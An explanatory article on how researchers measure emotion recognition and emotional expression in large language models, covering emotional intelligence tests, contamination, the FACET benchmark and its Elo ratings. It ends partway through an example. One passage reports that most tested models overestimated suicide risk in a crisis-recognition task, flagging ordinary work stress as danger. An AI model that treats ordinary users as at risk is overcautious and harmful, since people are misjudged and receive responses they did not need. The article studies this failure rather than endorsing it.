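# Emotion recognition and emotional expression in large language models

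## What it means for a model to recognise or express an emotion

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people talk to these chatbots about their personal troubles as well as asking for help with tasks such as homework. Researchers also use the models to sort posts, reviews and novels by emotion. Emotion recognition means naming the emotion that a text, or a person in a described situation, conveys. Emotional expression means the emotion that readers find in text that a model writes. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Many models do well on tests of identifying and explaining emotions, but the condolences and stories they write are often formulaic, muted or badly suited to the occasion, faults known together as shallow affect.

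Automatic emotion recognition is older than large language models, and the term has always covered several tasks. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists nine of them and warns that users often want one but choose a system that does another. With language models, people tend to confuse four questions.

### Four questions about one message

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) includes in its test material a short message from someone whose wife forgot their birthday. The message is labelled "sad" in EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations that crowdworkers wrote around 32 emotions. A researcher could ask a model to identify the emotion in the message, predict what a person would feel if a spouse forgot their birthday, write a reply, or write a new message in which readers would recognise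 the same sadness.

Even "the emotion a message conveys" can mean several things. In Mohammad's example of a tweet by Sara, what Sara feels, what she wants to convey, what a reader called Li thinks she feels and what Li feels on reading it can be four different emotions. In another opening line from the same collection, labelled "furious", the speaker says only that they spent five hours baking a cake. Presumably something happened to the cake, but the line gives no hint of it, so a model that answered "proud" would not have misread the words.

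Predicting what someone would feel in a situation depends more on understanding people than on understanding wording. According to appraisal theory, a family of ideas in psychology, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates an event, such as whether it matters to them, who caused it and whether they can do anything about it. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the same event can therefore frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent, and that cultures differ in the emotions they attach to an event. A fair test of whether a model can predict someone's feelings therefore has to describe the person well or accept more than one answer.

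Models can recognise the emotional weight of a situation described without emotion words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they have taken some Tylenol, a painkiller. As the researchers raised the dose towards a lethal level, changing nothing else, an internal activity pattern they had linked to "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" weakened.

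A model's answer also depends on how the question is asked. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each sum came in a separate prompt, most models gave gains more intense ratings than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway down the negative side. When two of the models rated all the sums in one list, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. One of them then rated gains and equal losses about equally, and the other rated losses more intensely. A single rating from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model links events to feelings in general.

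Replying is a different task from recognising emotion, because a good reply seldom carries the same emotion as the message. Bollepally and colleagues studied both recognition and reply in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal numbers, to identify which of ten emotions a short description of a situation conveyed. It was right 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the text, so much of the emotion could be identified from vocabulary alone. The model then answered 200 messages. On a measure of closeness to each message's labelled emotion, the messages averaged 0.239 and the replies 0.125. Replies to grateful messages were closer to gratitude than the messages themselves, while replies to furious messages moved furthest from the labelled emotion.

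That drop may be what a furious person needs. It may also reflect a trained preference for bland or positive language, and the prompt told the model to act as a medical assistant, which would not have encouraged an angry reply. The study has no human ratings of the replies, so it cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

When a user asks for a furious letter or a frightened character, the model has to convey that emotion, and the calm tone that suits a reply becomes a failure. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) lists recognition, response and production as separate lines of study in its literature review. A good score in one is weak evidence of how well a model does in the others.

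### Categories and scales

Researchers usually describe an emotion either as a category or as a position on a few scales. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic categories: surprise, happiness, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. Robert Plutchik proposed eight, in four opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise. Some of the theory behind such lists is now in serious doubt, especially the claim that certain emotions have the same facial expression everywhere. Mohammad still considers the categories useful because people use those words to talk about their emotions.

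The best-known scales are valence and arousal, which James Russell set out in 1980. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated the person feeling it is. Sadness and rage are both unpleasant, but sadness is low in arousal and rage is high. Contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. Fear and anger score similarly on both scales, since both are unpleasant and agitated. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, which is how much the person feels in control and helps distinguish fear from anger.

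The choice between categories and scales affects how serious a mistake is. Under a category scheme, a model that answers "terrified" where the label is "afraid" is as wrong as one that answers "grateful". On scales such as valence and arousal, "terrified" is nearly right. When Bollepally and colleagues trained probes to distinguish pairs of emotions, the probe for lonely and furious was right 98.8% of the time, but the one for afraid and terrified was right 60.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. The scales also seem to reflect how models represent emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites evidence that the main directions of variation among emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly match valence and arousal.

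### Whose emotion a label records

Perceived emotion is what onlookers think a writer felt. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) defines emotion recognition this way, as identifying what most people would think the speaker might have felt. Self-disclosed emotion is what the writer says they felt. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts in which people name their own feelings, and hid the emotion word for a model to fill in. One writer had just got a role in a film, and an onlooker reading only the first line would probably guess delight. The hidden word was "afraid", and the rest of the post explains that the director did not know the writer had no acting experience.

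Neither a writer's own emotion label nor an onlooker's directly measures what the writer felt. Mohammad notes that people cannot fully determine even their own emotional state. But a model can agree with onlookers and still miss what writers report, so a recognition score means little unless the reader knows who supplied the labels.

### Training, and where human judgement enters

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of mostly human writing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the models in *Olmo 3*, and published every stage of the training. Some grasp of emotion helps a model predict text, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo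 team first trained the model to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then used a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found internal patterns for 171 emotion concepts, which the model had largely acquired in pretraining. Post-training made patterns such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and high-intensity ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Because artificially strengthening a pattern changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic calls the patterns functional emotions. Goldenberg and Gross think the term claims too much. They argue that fear narrows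 a person's attention and speeds up their decisions, whereas Claude's patterns shift its output much as any other feature of the context would, so the patterns look more like learned concepts of emotions. Anthropic leaves open whether the model feels anything, and measuring what a model recognises or writes does not settle that question.

Human judgements of emotion affect both how language models are trained and how they are tested. People label the emotions in texts, developers train classifiers on the labels, and researchers use the classifiers to grade what language models write. People may also compare answers for preference training, which makes the tone they favour more common. Most tests of recognition also use human labels as the correct answers. If a test's annotators make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the training data, the test will not reveal those mistakes.

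Preference data doesn't have to come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs in which a larger model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. A bland tone in a finished assistant therefore may not reflect the taste of human raters.

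### Two scores

Studies of emotion recognition often report F1, which combines precision and recall for one emotion. For fear, precision is the share of texts the model called fearful that have that label in the dataset, and recall is the share of texts with that label that the model found. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all the emotions.

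Suppose 95 of 100 texts are joyful and 5 are fearful. A model labels 4 of the 5 fearful texts correctly but also labels 18 joyful ones fearful. It is right on 81 texts, and its F1 for joy is about 0.9. Its F1 for fear is only about 0.3, despite a recall of 0.8, because only 4 of the 22 texts it labels fearful are fearful. Macro-F1 gives both emotions equal weight, even though nearly all the texts are joyful, so it is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. A model that labelled every text joyful would be right on 95 texts but have a macro-F1 of 0.49.

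Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what luck would produce. If they agree on 70 of 100 texts and chance predicts 50, then

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

A value of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing for larger groups of annotators. A low value can mean that the annotators were careless or that the texts support more than one reading.

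*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared third parties' emotion labels with the writers' own labels for 729 social media posts. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Human annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.40, which is low but higher than either human group's score.

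### What "shallow" can mean

Recognition tests have an answer key. Emotional writing has none, so anyone who calls it shallow has to decide what to count.

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) breaks each reply into parts by function, such as paraphrasing, validating or advising, and counts how many replies follow the same order. A reader who sees only one reply cannot notice this repeated structure, and may like the reply very much.

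Other researchers look for a lack of intense emotion. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models continue human stories and used a classifier to find the share of sentences that carry conflict, surprise or curiosity. Such sentences made up about 41% of the human text from *The New Yorker* but only 23% of that from StoryStar, a self-publishing site, so the same machine-written story could seem short on intense emotion compared with *The New Yorker* but normal compared with StoryStar.

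Models sometimes express more emotion than people do. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), people and models both played patients, and 69.3% of the people's replies were neutral. The models' share was 18.3 percentage points lower, and their replies showed more fear, disgust and sadness. Mixtral-8x7B differed most from the human pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed least.

Intensity is also separate from pleasantness. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) used a word-counting program to score support messages for people who had suffered verbal harassment. Models' messages scored 76.7 for positive tone, compared with 26.7 for mental health professionals' and 25.6 for lay people's. By this measure the models expressed strong warmth, but a word count cannot show whether that much warmth suited the recipient.

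How well a reply suits the person is harder to measure. *LLUMI* (2026), a study of writing assistance for mental health support, converts the message and the reply into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes how closely the vectors point in the same direction. This can detect a reply about the wrong subject but can easily miss one that has the wrong tone, and a reply that repeats the message would score very high.

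Variety between answers can only be measured across many replies. *LLUMI* measures it as each reply's distance from the average of all the replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also compares answers across models. When 25 models each gave 50 answers to an open-ended question, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, whereas answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original threshold for convergence. Some excess similarity remained after this correction, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Still, 604 of the 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected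 from 15 recent models involved a river. Neither team asked a matching group of people the same question, so it is unknown how many of them would also have mentioned a river.

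## Emotional intelligence tests on which models outscore people

Psychologists use the term "ability emotional intelligence" for skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions, which they measure with questions that have right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in the original validation studies.

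### The five tests

Each item describes a situation and offers a fixed set of answers. Only two of the five tests, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, test whether the taker can identify what someone feels. The other three cover what to do or think in emotional situations. Much of the 81% therefore reflects knowledge of coping and conflict rather than emotion recognition.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Basis of the correct answers | People | Models |
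|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), 42 items | Usually picks the emotion a character most likely feels, from five | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), 20 items | Picks the pair of emotions a character feels, from five pairs | Cues that theory and earlier research link to each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), 44 items | Picks the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation, from four | Experts' judgement | 52% | 78% |
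| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation part, 28 items | Picks the two thoughts they would have in a tense moment at work, from four | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo, Management part, 20 items | Picks what they would do about a colleague's or client's emotion, from five | Conflict management theory | 45% | 75% |

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a STEU item about Kevin, who has been in his job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The options are pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt, and the correct answer is joy. Guilt doesn't fit because Kevin has done nothing wrong. He already has the news he might have hoped for, which rules out hope, and no threat has passed that would leave him relieved. In appraisal theory, pride comes from reaching a goal through one's own actions, and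 the item mentions no effort on Kevin's part. A reader could fairly object that people usually earn their promotions, so Kevin might well feel proud. Joy is the single best answer only if one applies the theory's definitions quite strictly.

### The human benchmark

Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, averaging 76%.

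The human averages come from samples of 112 to 200 people, many of them students. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave three of the tests to new groups of adults, two of the averages barely changed, and the one for GECo Management rose from 45% to 54%, still far below the models' 75%.

The instructions are a bigger problem. In the two GECo tests, people choose what they themselves would think or do, but Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. In one Regulation item, after you finish an important project, your boss complains that you neglected your other work. One option is to think that the boss is always unfair and that you should consider quitting. A person who would think that may well choose that option, but a model has no habit of brooding to report.

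People scored 56% on GECo Regulation, where picking two of the four thoughts at random would score 50% on average. Many of them probably chose the thoughts they would actually have rather than the best ones, though it is also possible that they know very little about coping. The models lead by 30 points on each GECo test and by 18 to 26 points on the other three. The smaller lead is probably a fairer estimate, because on those three tests people are also looking for the best answer.

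### New items written by ChatGPT-4

In the second half of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote its own versions of the tests. Schlegel and colleagues gave it the correct answers to the items it had got wrong, then asked it for new situations, answer options and correct answers. To check that it had not just reworded the originals, they had 434 people rate pairs of old and new situations for similarity. About 12% of the 105 new situations scored 5 or more out of 7 against at least one original. In the new situation from one of the closest matches, a woman feels lonely after her favourite colleague moves to another branch. In the original, two people who have shared an office for years lose touch when one gets a new job.

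Another 467 people then each took the original and new versions of one test, plus a vocabulary test and a second emotional intelligence test. A small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference between two versions, so failing to find one doesn't show that they are the same. The researchers therefore used equivalence testing. They decided in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible (a fifth of a standard deviation for scores and ratings, 0.15 for correlations) and checked whether the data ruled out anything larger.

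Difficulty was the only property that passed, with people getting 62% of the original items right and 63% of the new ones. That result is weaker than it looks because it pools five tests whose differences cancelled out. People scored higher on the new STEM items than on the originals (93% versus 69%), but lower on the new GEMOK-Blends items than on the originals (47% versus 68%). ChatGPT-4 also set the correct answers, so a new item that few people got right may be hard or may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

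The study did not establish equivalence for six other properties:

- how clear people found the items
- how realistic they found them
- how varied the situations were
- internal consistency, meaning how far the items in a test measure the same thing
- correlation with vocabulary
- correlation with the other emotional intelligence test

The average differences were small, all below a quarter of a standard deviation. On scales from 0 to 100, the new items scored 82.1 for clarity and 80.8 for realism, compared with 81.0 and 79.6 for the originals. The new tests correlated slightly less with the other emotional intelligence test, at 0.24 compared with 0.32 for the originals. Schlegel and colleagues write that no confidence interval went beyond half a standard deviation, but the one they print for internal consistency extends to 0.55.

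People's scores on the old and new versions had an average correlation of 0.46, ranging from 0.27 for GEMOK-Blends to 0.74 for GECo Regulation. At 0.46, scores on one version account for about a fifth of the variation in scores on the other. Short tests with low internal consistency rarely correlate strongly even when they measure the same skill, so this is reasonable evidence that the versions overlap, but not that they are interchangeable. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, Schlegel calls the new tests "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests", a stronger claim than the equivalence tests support.

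### From a high score to understanding

The paper concludes only that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions and how people regulate them. In a blog post, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the researchers go further and argue that the ability to both solve and write such tests reflects a high level of conceptual understanding. There are several reasons to doubt that inference.

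The multiple-choice format helps models find the right answer. In the question about Kevin's promotion, most of the task is ruling out three options. People get the same help, so the format doesn't explain the models' lead, but the score doesn't show how a model would describe Kevin's feelings without the options. A high score on one test also doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% on the STEU but 40% on the SEE-48, another emotion recognition test. GPT-5 scored only about 67 for openly shown emotions on FACET, the test in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026).

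The answer keys are also open to dispute. Fang and colleagues had nine annotators flag STEU items whose answer might reasonably depend on the person's background, and dropped nine of the 42 as a result. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and colleagues in which people rated some of a model's "wrong" STEU answers as plausible. A sensible answer from anyone can lose marks under such keys. The keys may still favour models, which were probably trained on a good deal of psychology writing, whereas most test-takers have never heard of appraisal theory.

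Models may also have seen the tests during training, a problem known as contamination. The full STEU and STEM are in an online supplement to a 2008 paper, and the GEMOK-Blends items are online too. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in four questionnaires on personality and values. They hid the most informative word in each item and asked 21 models to restore it. GPT-5 restored the word in 79% of items and GPT-4o in 40%. Some of the words can be guessed from the rest of the sentence, and none of the questionnaires measures emotional intelligence, so the result shows only that contamination is a realistic concern for emotional intelligence tests.

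Memorisation probably doesn't explain the models' whole lead over people. The six models averaged about 80% both on the two GECo tests, whose items are copyrighted and so less likely to be in training data, and on the three tests whose items are online. This comparison is rough because it is easier to score well on GECo Regulation by guessing. ChatGPT-4's new items also suggest this, though less strongly than they would if it hadn't written them just after working through the originals.

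Irrelevant information can also change the models' answers. Fang and colleagues ran the trimmed STEU on 15 models from 2024 and 2025, with and without a profile of the user in the model's instructions. The items are about other people, so the profile should make no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77.4% when the user was disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 90B lost about 20 points. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost less than three points, and the small Qwen3 4B did slightly better with a profile, so only some models have this weakness.

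It is also unclear how much these tests measure social skill even in people. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* reports that people's scores on emotion recognition tests rose with their vocabulary, general knowledge and knowledge of fiction authors, but did not correlate with their social and emotional functioning. A test that partly measures verbal knowledge would overstate a language model's emotional intelligence. The link with vocabulary looks weaker for the five tests here, with an average correlation of 0.24, ranging from roughly zero for the short form of the STEM to 0.39 for GECo Management.

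Finally, the tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and the models learned mostly from Western text. One STEM item is about a newcomer in an unfriendly workplace, and whether he should start conversations depends a lot on local manners. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Schlegel told Science X (*Large language models excel at creating and solving emotional intelligence tests*, 2025) that the team planned to study the models' cultural sensitivity and how they perform in less structured, real-life conversations.

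### Results from newer models

The results for models released in 2026 come from newer tests, some of them harder. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (Bommana, Saim and Jiang, 2026) uses 1,000 one-sentence scenes, written with the help of GPT-5.2, in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another. For instance, Maya wins a raffle while Lena, the runner-up, argues with the staff. The sentences contain no emotion words, and the model picks one of five emotions for each person. GPT-5.5 did best of seven models, with a macro-F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for the two human annotators.

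That gap exaggerates the difference, because Bommana and colleagues scored the annotators against answers the annotators had agreed on themselves. Most of GPT-5.5's mistakes involved pleasant emotions. It identified only 20% of the cases of joy and labelled many of the rest as relief. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, scored 0.66, almost the same as GPT-5.5. If the test mainly measured general ability, GPT-5.5 should have done clearly better, since it is much newer. More likely, the models all tend to distinguish joy from relief differently from these two annotators.

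*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with people. The researchers collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people who also named their own feelings. For 500 of these accounts, five other people read each one and guessed the writer's feelings. For unpleasant emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged an F1 of 0.64 per story and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the human readers. For pleasant emotions, the readers did better, averaging 0.62, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude. On macro-F1, both models slightly outscored the readers even for pleasant emotions.

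Sun and colleagues also had the models write out how the person had judged the event, for example whether they felt in control of it, before naming the emotions. GPT-5.2's score for unpleasant emotions fell by 0.10 and Claude's by 0.06. If the models worked out emotions from such judgements, this step should have raised their scores or left them unchanged. A model can evidently name the right emotion without being able to give a useful explanation of why it is right. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations, which may have made their answers less accurate.

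*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) tested models on open conversation of the kind Schlegel had in mind. Eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots and could tag any of their own turns with how they felt, using a list of 20 emotion words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict the tags. Ten of the models had an F1 of 0.13 to 0.14. Giving partial credit for similar emotions raised the best score only to 0.28.

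No human observers attempted the same task, so these low scores don't show that people would do better. The list includes near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous", and tagging was optional, so a correct guess could easily count as a mistake. The models differed much more when they had to predict which of two replies the person would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 65% of the time, and several others did little better than chance. A model's score at naming emotions was a poor predictor of its score at predicting preferences.

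## The FACET test: recognising an emotion and responding to it

The Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET) measures how well each model recognises emotions and how well it responds to them. Psychologists and computer scientists at universities in Shanghai and Beijing built it and gave it to nine models from 2025. Their paper, *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, reports that models that were good at naming emotions were often poor at replying to people who felt them. Their clearest example is GPT-5, which ranked second in both Chinese and English on the questions with correct answers, but ninth in Chinese and eighth in English for its replies.

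### Tasks with a correct answer

The test has 480 items, each in both Chinese and English. Five of its ten tasks have an answer key, and each of those five has 60 items. The last two columns show the average score of the nine models.

| Task | What the model does | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent emotion recognition | Names the emotion in a first-person account that expresses it openly | 60% | 51% |
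| Hidden emotion recognition | Names the emotion behind the last remark in a conversation, where the speaker conceals it | 47% | 29% |
| Emotion prediction | Names what someone would feel in a described situation | 48% | 43% |
| Social adequacy | Picks the best way to handle a delicate social situation | 64% | 64% |
| Crisis recognition | Rates a person's suicide risk on a scale from 1 to 5 | 57% | 54% |

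In tasks where the model names an emotion, it chooses from 62 labels. Most of the tests on which models averaged 81% offered only four or five options, so lower scores are expected here. Some items also have more than one correct label.

Language models wrote the first drafts of the items, though the researchers call them "expert-crafted". OpenAI's o3 produced a pilot set, which psychologists rewrote into 228 examples. Claude Sonnet 4 used these to write more than 800 candidates, which the psychologists revised and filtered down to the final 480. Claude Sonnet 4 also took the test and came third on the keyed tasks in both languages. Writing the drafts may have helped it a little.

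Some of the test's answer keys are debatable. In one social adequacy item, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom behave promiscuously at his bachelor party. The day before the ceremony, the bride asks whether you noticed anything unusual. The key's correct answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom is scored as wrong, though many sensible people would choose it.

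Among the tasks that require reasoning about a situation, the models differed most clearly in crisis recognition. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77% and GLM-4.5 34%. Most models tended to overestimate the danger. Several assigned a raised risk level to someone who complained about work stress but was looking forward to a holiday.

### Judging replies in pairs

In the other five tasks, the model replies to someone who describes a problem. Between them, the tasks test whether the reply has a tone that suits the person's mood, shows understanding, helps the person explore the feeling, offers a useful way of coping, and sounds natural. The tasks have no correct answer, so a judge compares two models' replies to the same message and picks the better one.

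Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies and was also one of the nine models tested. The researchers removed the models' names from the replies and had Gemini judge each pair twice, in both orders, because model judges often favour a reply for its position. Gemini also rated each win on a scale from a slight to an overwhelming advantage. Gemini was instructed to penalise long replies. An English reply of 300 to 480 words lost one level of advantage, and a longer one had to be much better than the other reply to win.

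To choose a judge, the researchers had three psychology experts label replies to 75 questions and measured how well seven models agreed with the experts. GPT-5 had the highest overall agreement, with a kappa of 0.67, and Gemini had 0.64. The researchers chose Gemini because its agreement varied least between tasks and was the highest on naturalness, at 0.57 compared with GPT-5's 0.43.

The results of the comparisons become Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. A model's rating rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and beating a strong opponent raises it more than beating a weak one. Many leaderboards calculate the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, including EQ-Bench, a public ranking of language models' emotional intelligence. It gives each contestant a strength, *a* for model A and *b* for model B, and assumes that

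P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

The strengths that best fit all the recorded wins and losses are then rescaled, so that one unit of strength becomes 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. If A leads B by *d* points, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal ratings predict a win rate of 50%, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. A rating of 1,200 therefore does not show whether a model's replies are good by human standards, and FACET has no human contestants to compare them with.

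FACET calculates its ratings with a related method called TrueSkill, which estimates each model's ability and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every comparison. FACET modifies TrueSkill so that a decisive win changes the ratings more than a narrow one, an idea taken from EQ-Bench.

### GPT-5 and Kimi-K2

The table shows six of the nine models, with each model's rank in brackets. Kimi-K2 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

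| Model | Keyed tasks, Chinese | Keyed tasks, English | Dialogue rating, Chinese | Dialogue rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% (1) | 57.4% (1) | 1,088 (3) | 1,041 (7) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% (2) | 53.8% (2) | 825 (9) | 949 (8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% (5) | 44.0% (7) | 1,054 (4) | 1,164 (2) |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 54.2% (6) | 49.7% (4) | 1,252 (1) | 1,080 (5) |
| Kimi-K2 | 51.8% (7) | 46.9% (6) | 1,214 (2) | 1,263 (1) |
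| Qwen3-235B | 47.1% (8) | 39.8% (9) | 996 (6) | 891 (9) |

GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 nearly swapped places between the two kinds of task, but Qwen3 came last on both in English, and Gemini did well on both in Chinese. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, that is indistinguishable from no relationship. The results support the claim that recognition scores are a poor guide to the quality of replies, but they don't show that being good at one makes a model worse at the other.

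Kimi-K2's lead over GPT-5 in English is 1,262.9 − 949.2 = 313.7 points. The Elo formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−313.7/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.164) ≈ 0.86,

so Kimi should win about 86% of their comparisons. According to the researchers, GPT-5 won only 1.43% of them, leaving out draws, which means Kimi won 98.6%. A win rate that high would normally correspond to a lead of about 735 points. The other head-to-head results they give for GPT-5 can be checked in the same way:

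| GPT-5's opponent | Opponent's lead | Predicted win rate | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, English | 314 | 86% | 98.6% |
| Kimi-K2, Chinese | 389 | 90% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, English | 215 | 78% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Chinese | 229 | 79% | 66.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, English | 130 | 68% | 91.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, Chinese | 427 | 92% | 65.3% |

Draws could explain the mismatch for Kimi in English. Gemini had to pick a winner every time, so a draw presumably means that it picked a different reply when their order was reversed. If a quarter of the comparisons were draws and each counted as half a win, Kimi's 98.6% would fall to 86%.

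Doubao's reported win rate in Chinese is far below the prediction. Draws can't explain this, because counting them would bring the win rate even closer to 50%. Perhaps Doubao won by large margins, which raise a rating more than narrow wins do. Each rating also has to fit the model's results against all its opponents, and the 400-point formula may not suit ratings from a modified TrueSkill system. The ratings are therefore more useful for ranking the models than for predicting how often one would beat another.

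### Hidden emotions in Chinese and English

Every model scored lower on hidden emotions than on apparent ones, in both languages. In English, Gemini scored highest on hidden emotions, at 38.3%, while GPT-5 scored 31.9% and Kimi-K2 23.3%. The researchers call this weakness a universal bottleneck.

In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature without suggesting any improvement. The junior colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct answer is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose "grievance". According to the researchers, the models often mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. The mistake matters because someone who is pushing back needs a different reply from someone who feels hurt.

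Still, the labels overlap a good deal. Besides dissatisfaction and aversion, the list includes resentment, annoyance, irritability, frustration and anger. "Grievance", an odd name for a feeling in English, is probably a translation of the Chinese *weiqu*, the hurt of being treated unfairly. Without scores from people choosing from the same list, it's hard to know how much of the difficulty comes from reading the situation and how much from guessing which label the experts preferred.

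The researchers don't state which language the items were first written in, but several details point to Chinese. They chose the 62 labels partly for their relevance to how people express emotion in Chinese, and they describe the English results on hidden emotions as "cross-lingual transfer". Some of the English wording is also strange. In another item, Mary discovers that her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. After he makes excuses, she remarks on how happily the two are chatting and asks, "do you want me to avoid it?" An English speaker would more likely ask whether she should leave them to it.

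The researchers checked that the versions matched by using back-translation, translating the text back into its original language and comparing it with the original. This catches changes in meaning but can easily miss unnatural phrasing, and the phrasing in these items is often the main clue to what the speaker feels.

All nine models scored lower overall on the keyed tasks in English than in Chinese, even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which come from American companies. The average was 18 points lower in English for hidden emotions but no lower for social adequacy, where the options are courses of action rather than emotion labels. The drop is more likely to come from labels and indirect remarks losing something in translation than from the models understanding English situations less well, which should have lowered their social adequacy scores too. The 38.3% ceiling therefore probably overstates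 how badly models read hidden emotions in ordinary English. The Chinese scores are better evidence of a real weakness, since even there the average was 13 points lower for hidden emotions than for apparent ones.

### The anniversary dinner

One dialogue item comes from a woman who took the day off for her wedding anniversary and prepared a candlelit dinner. Her husband came home at ten at night without a gift. Only a week earlier, he had told a colleague not to forget his wife's birthday. She forced herself to smile through the meal but was deeply hurt.

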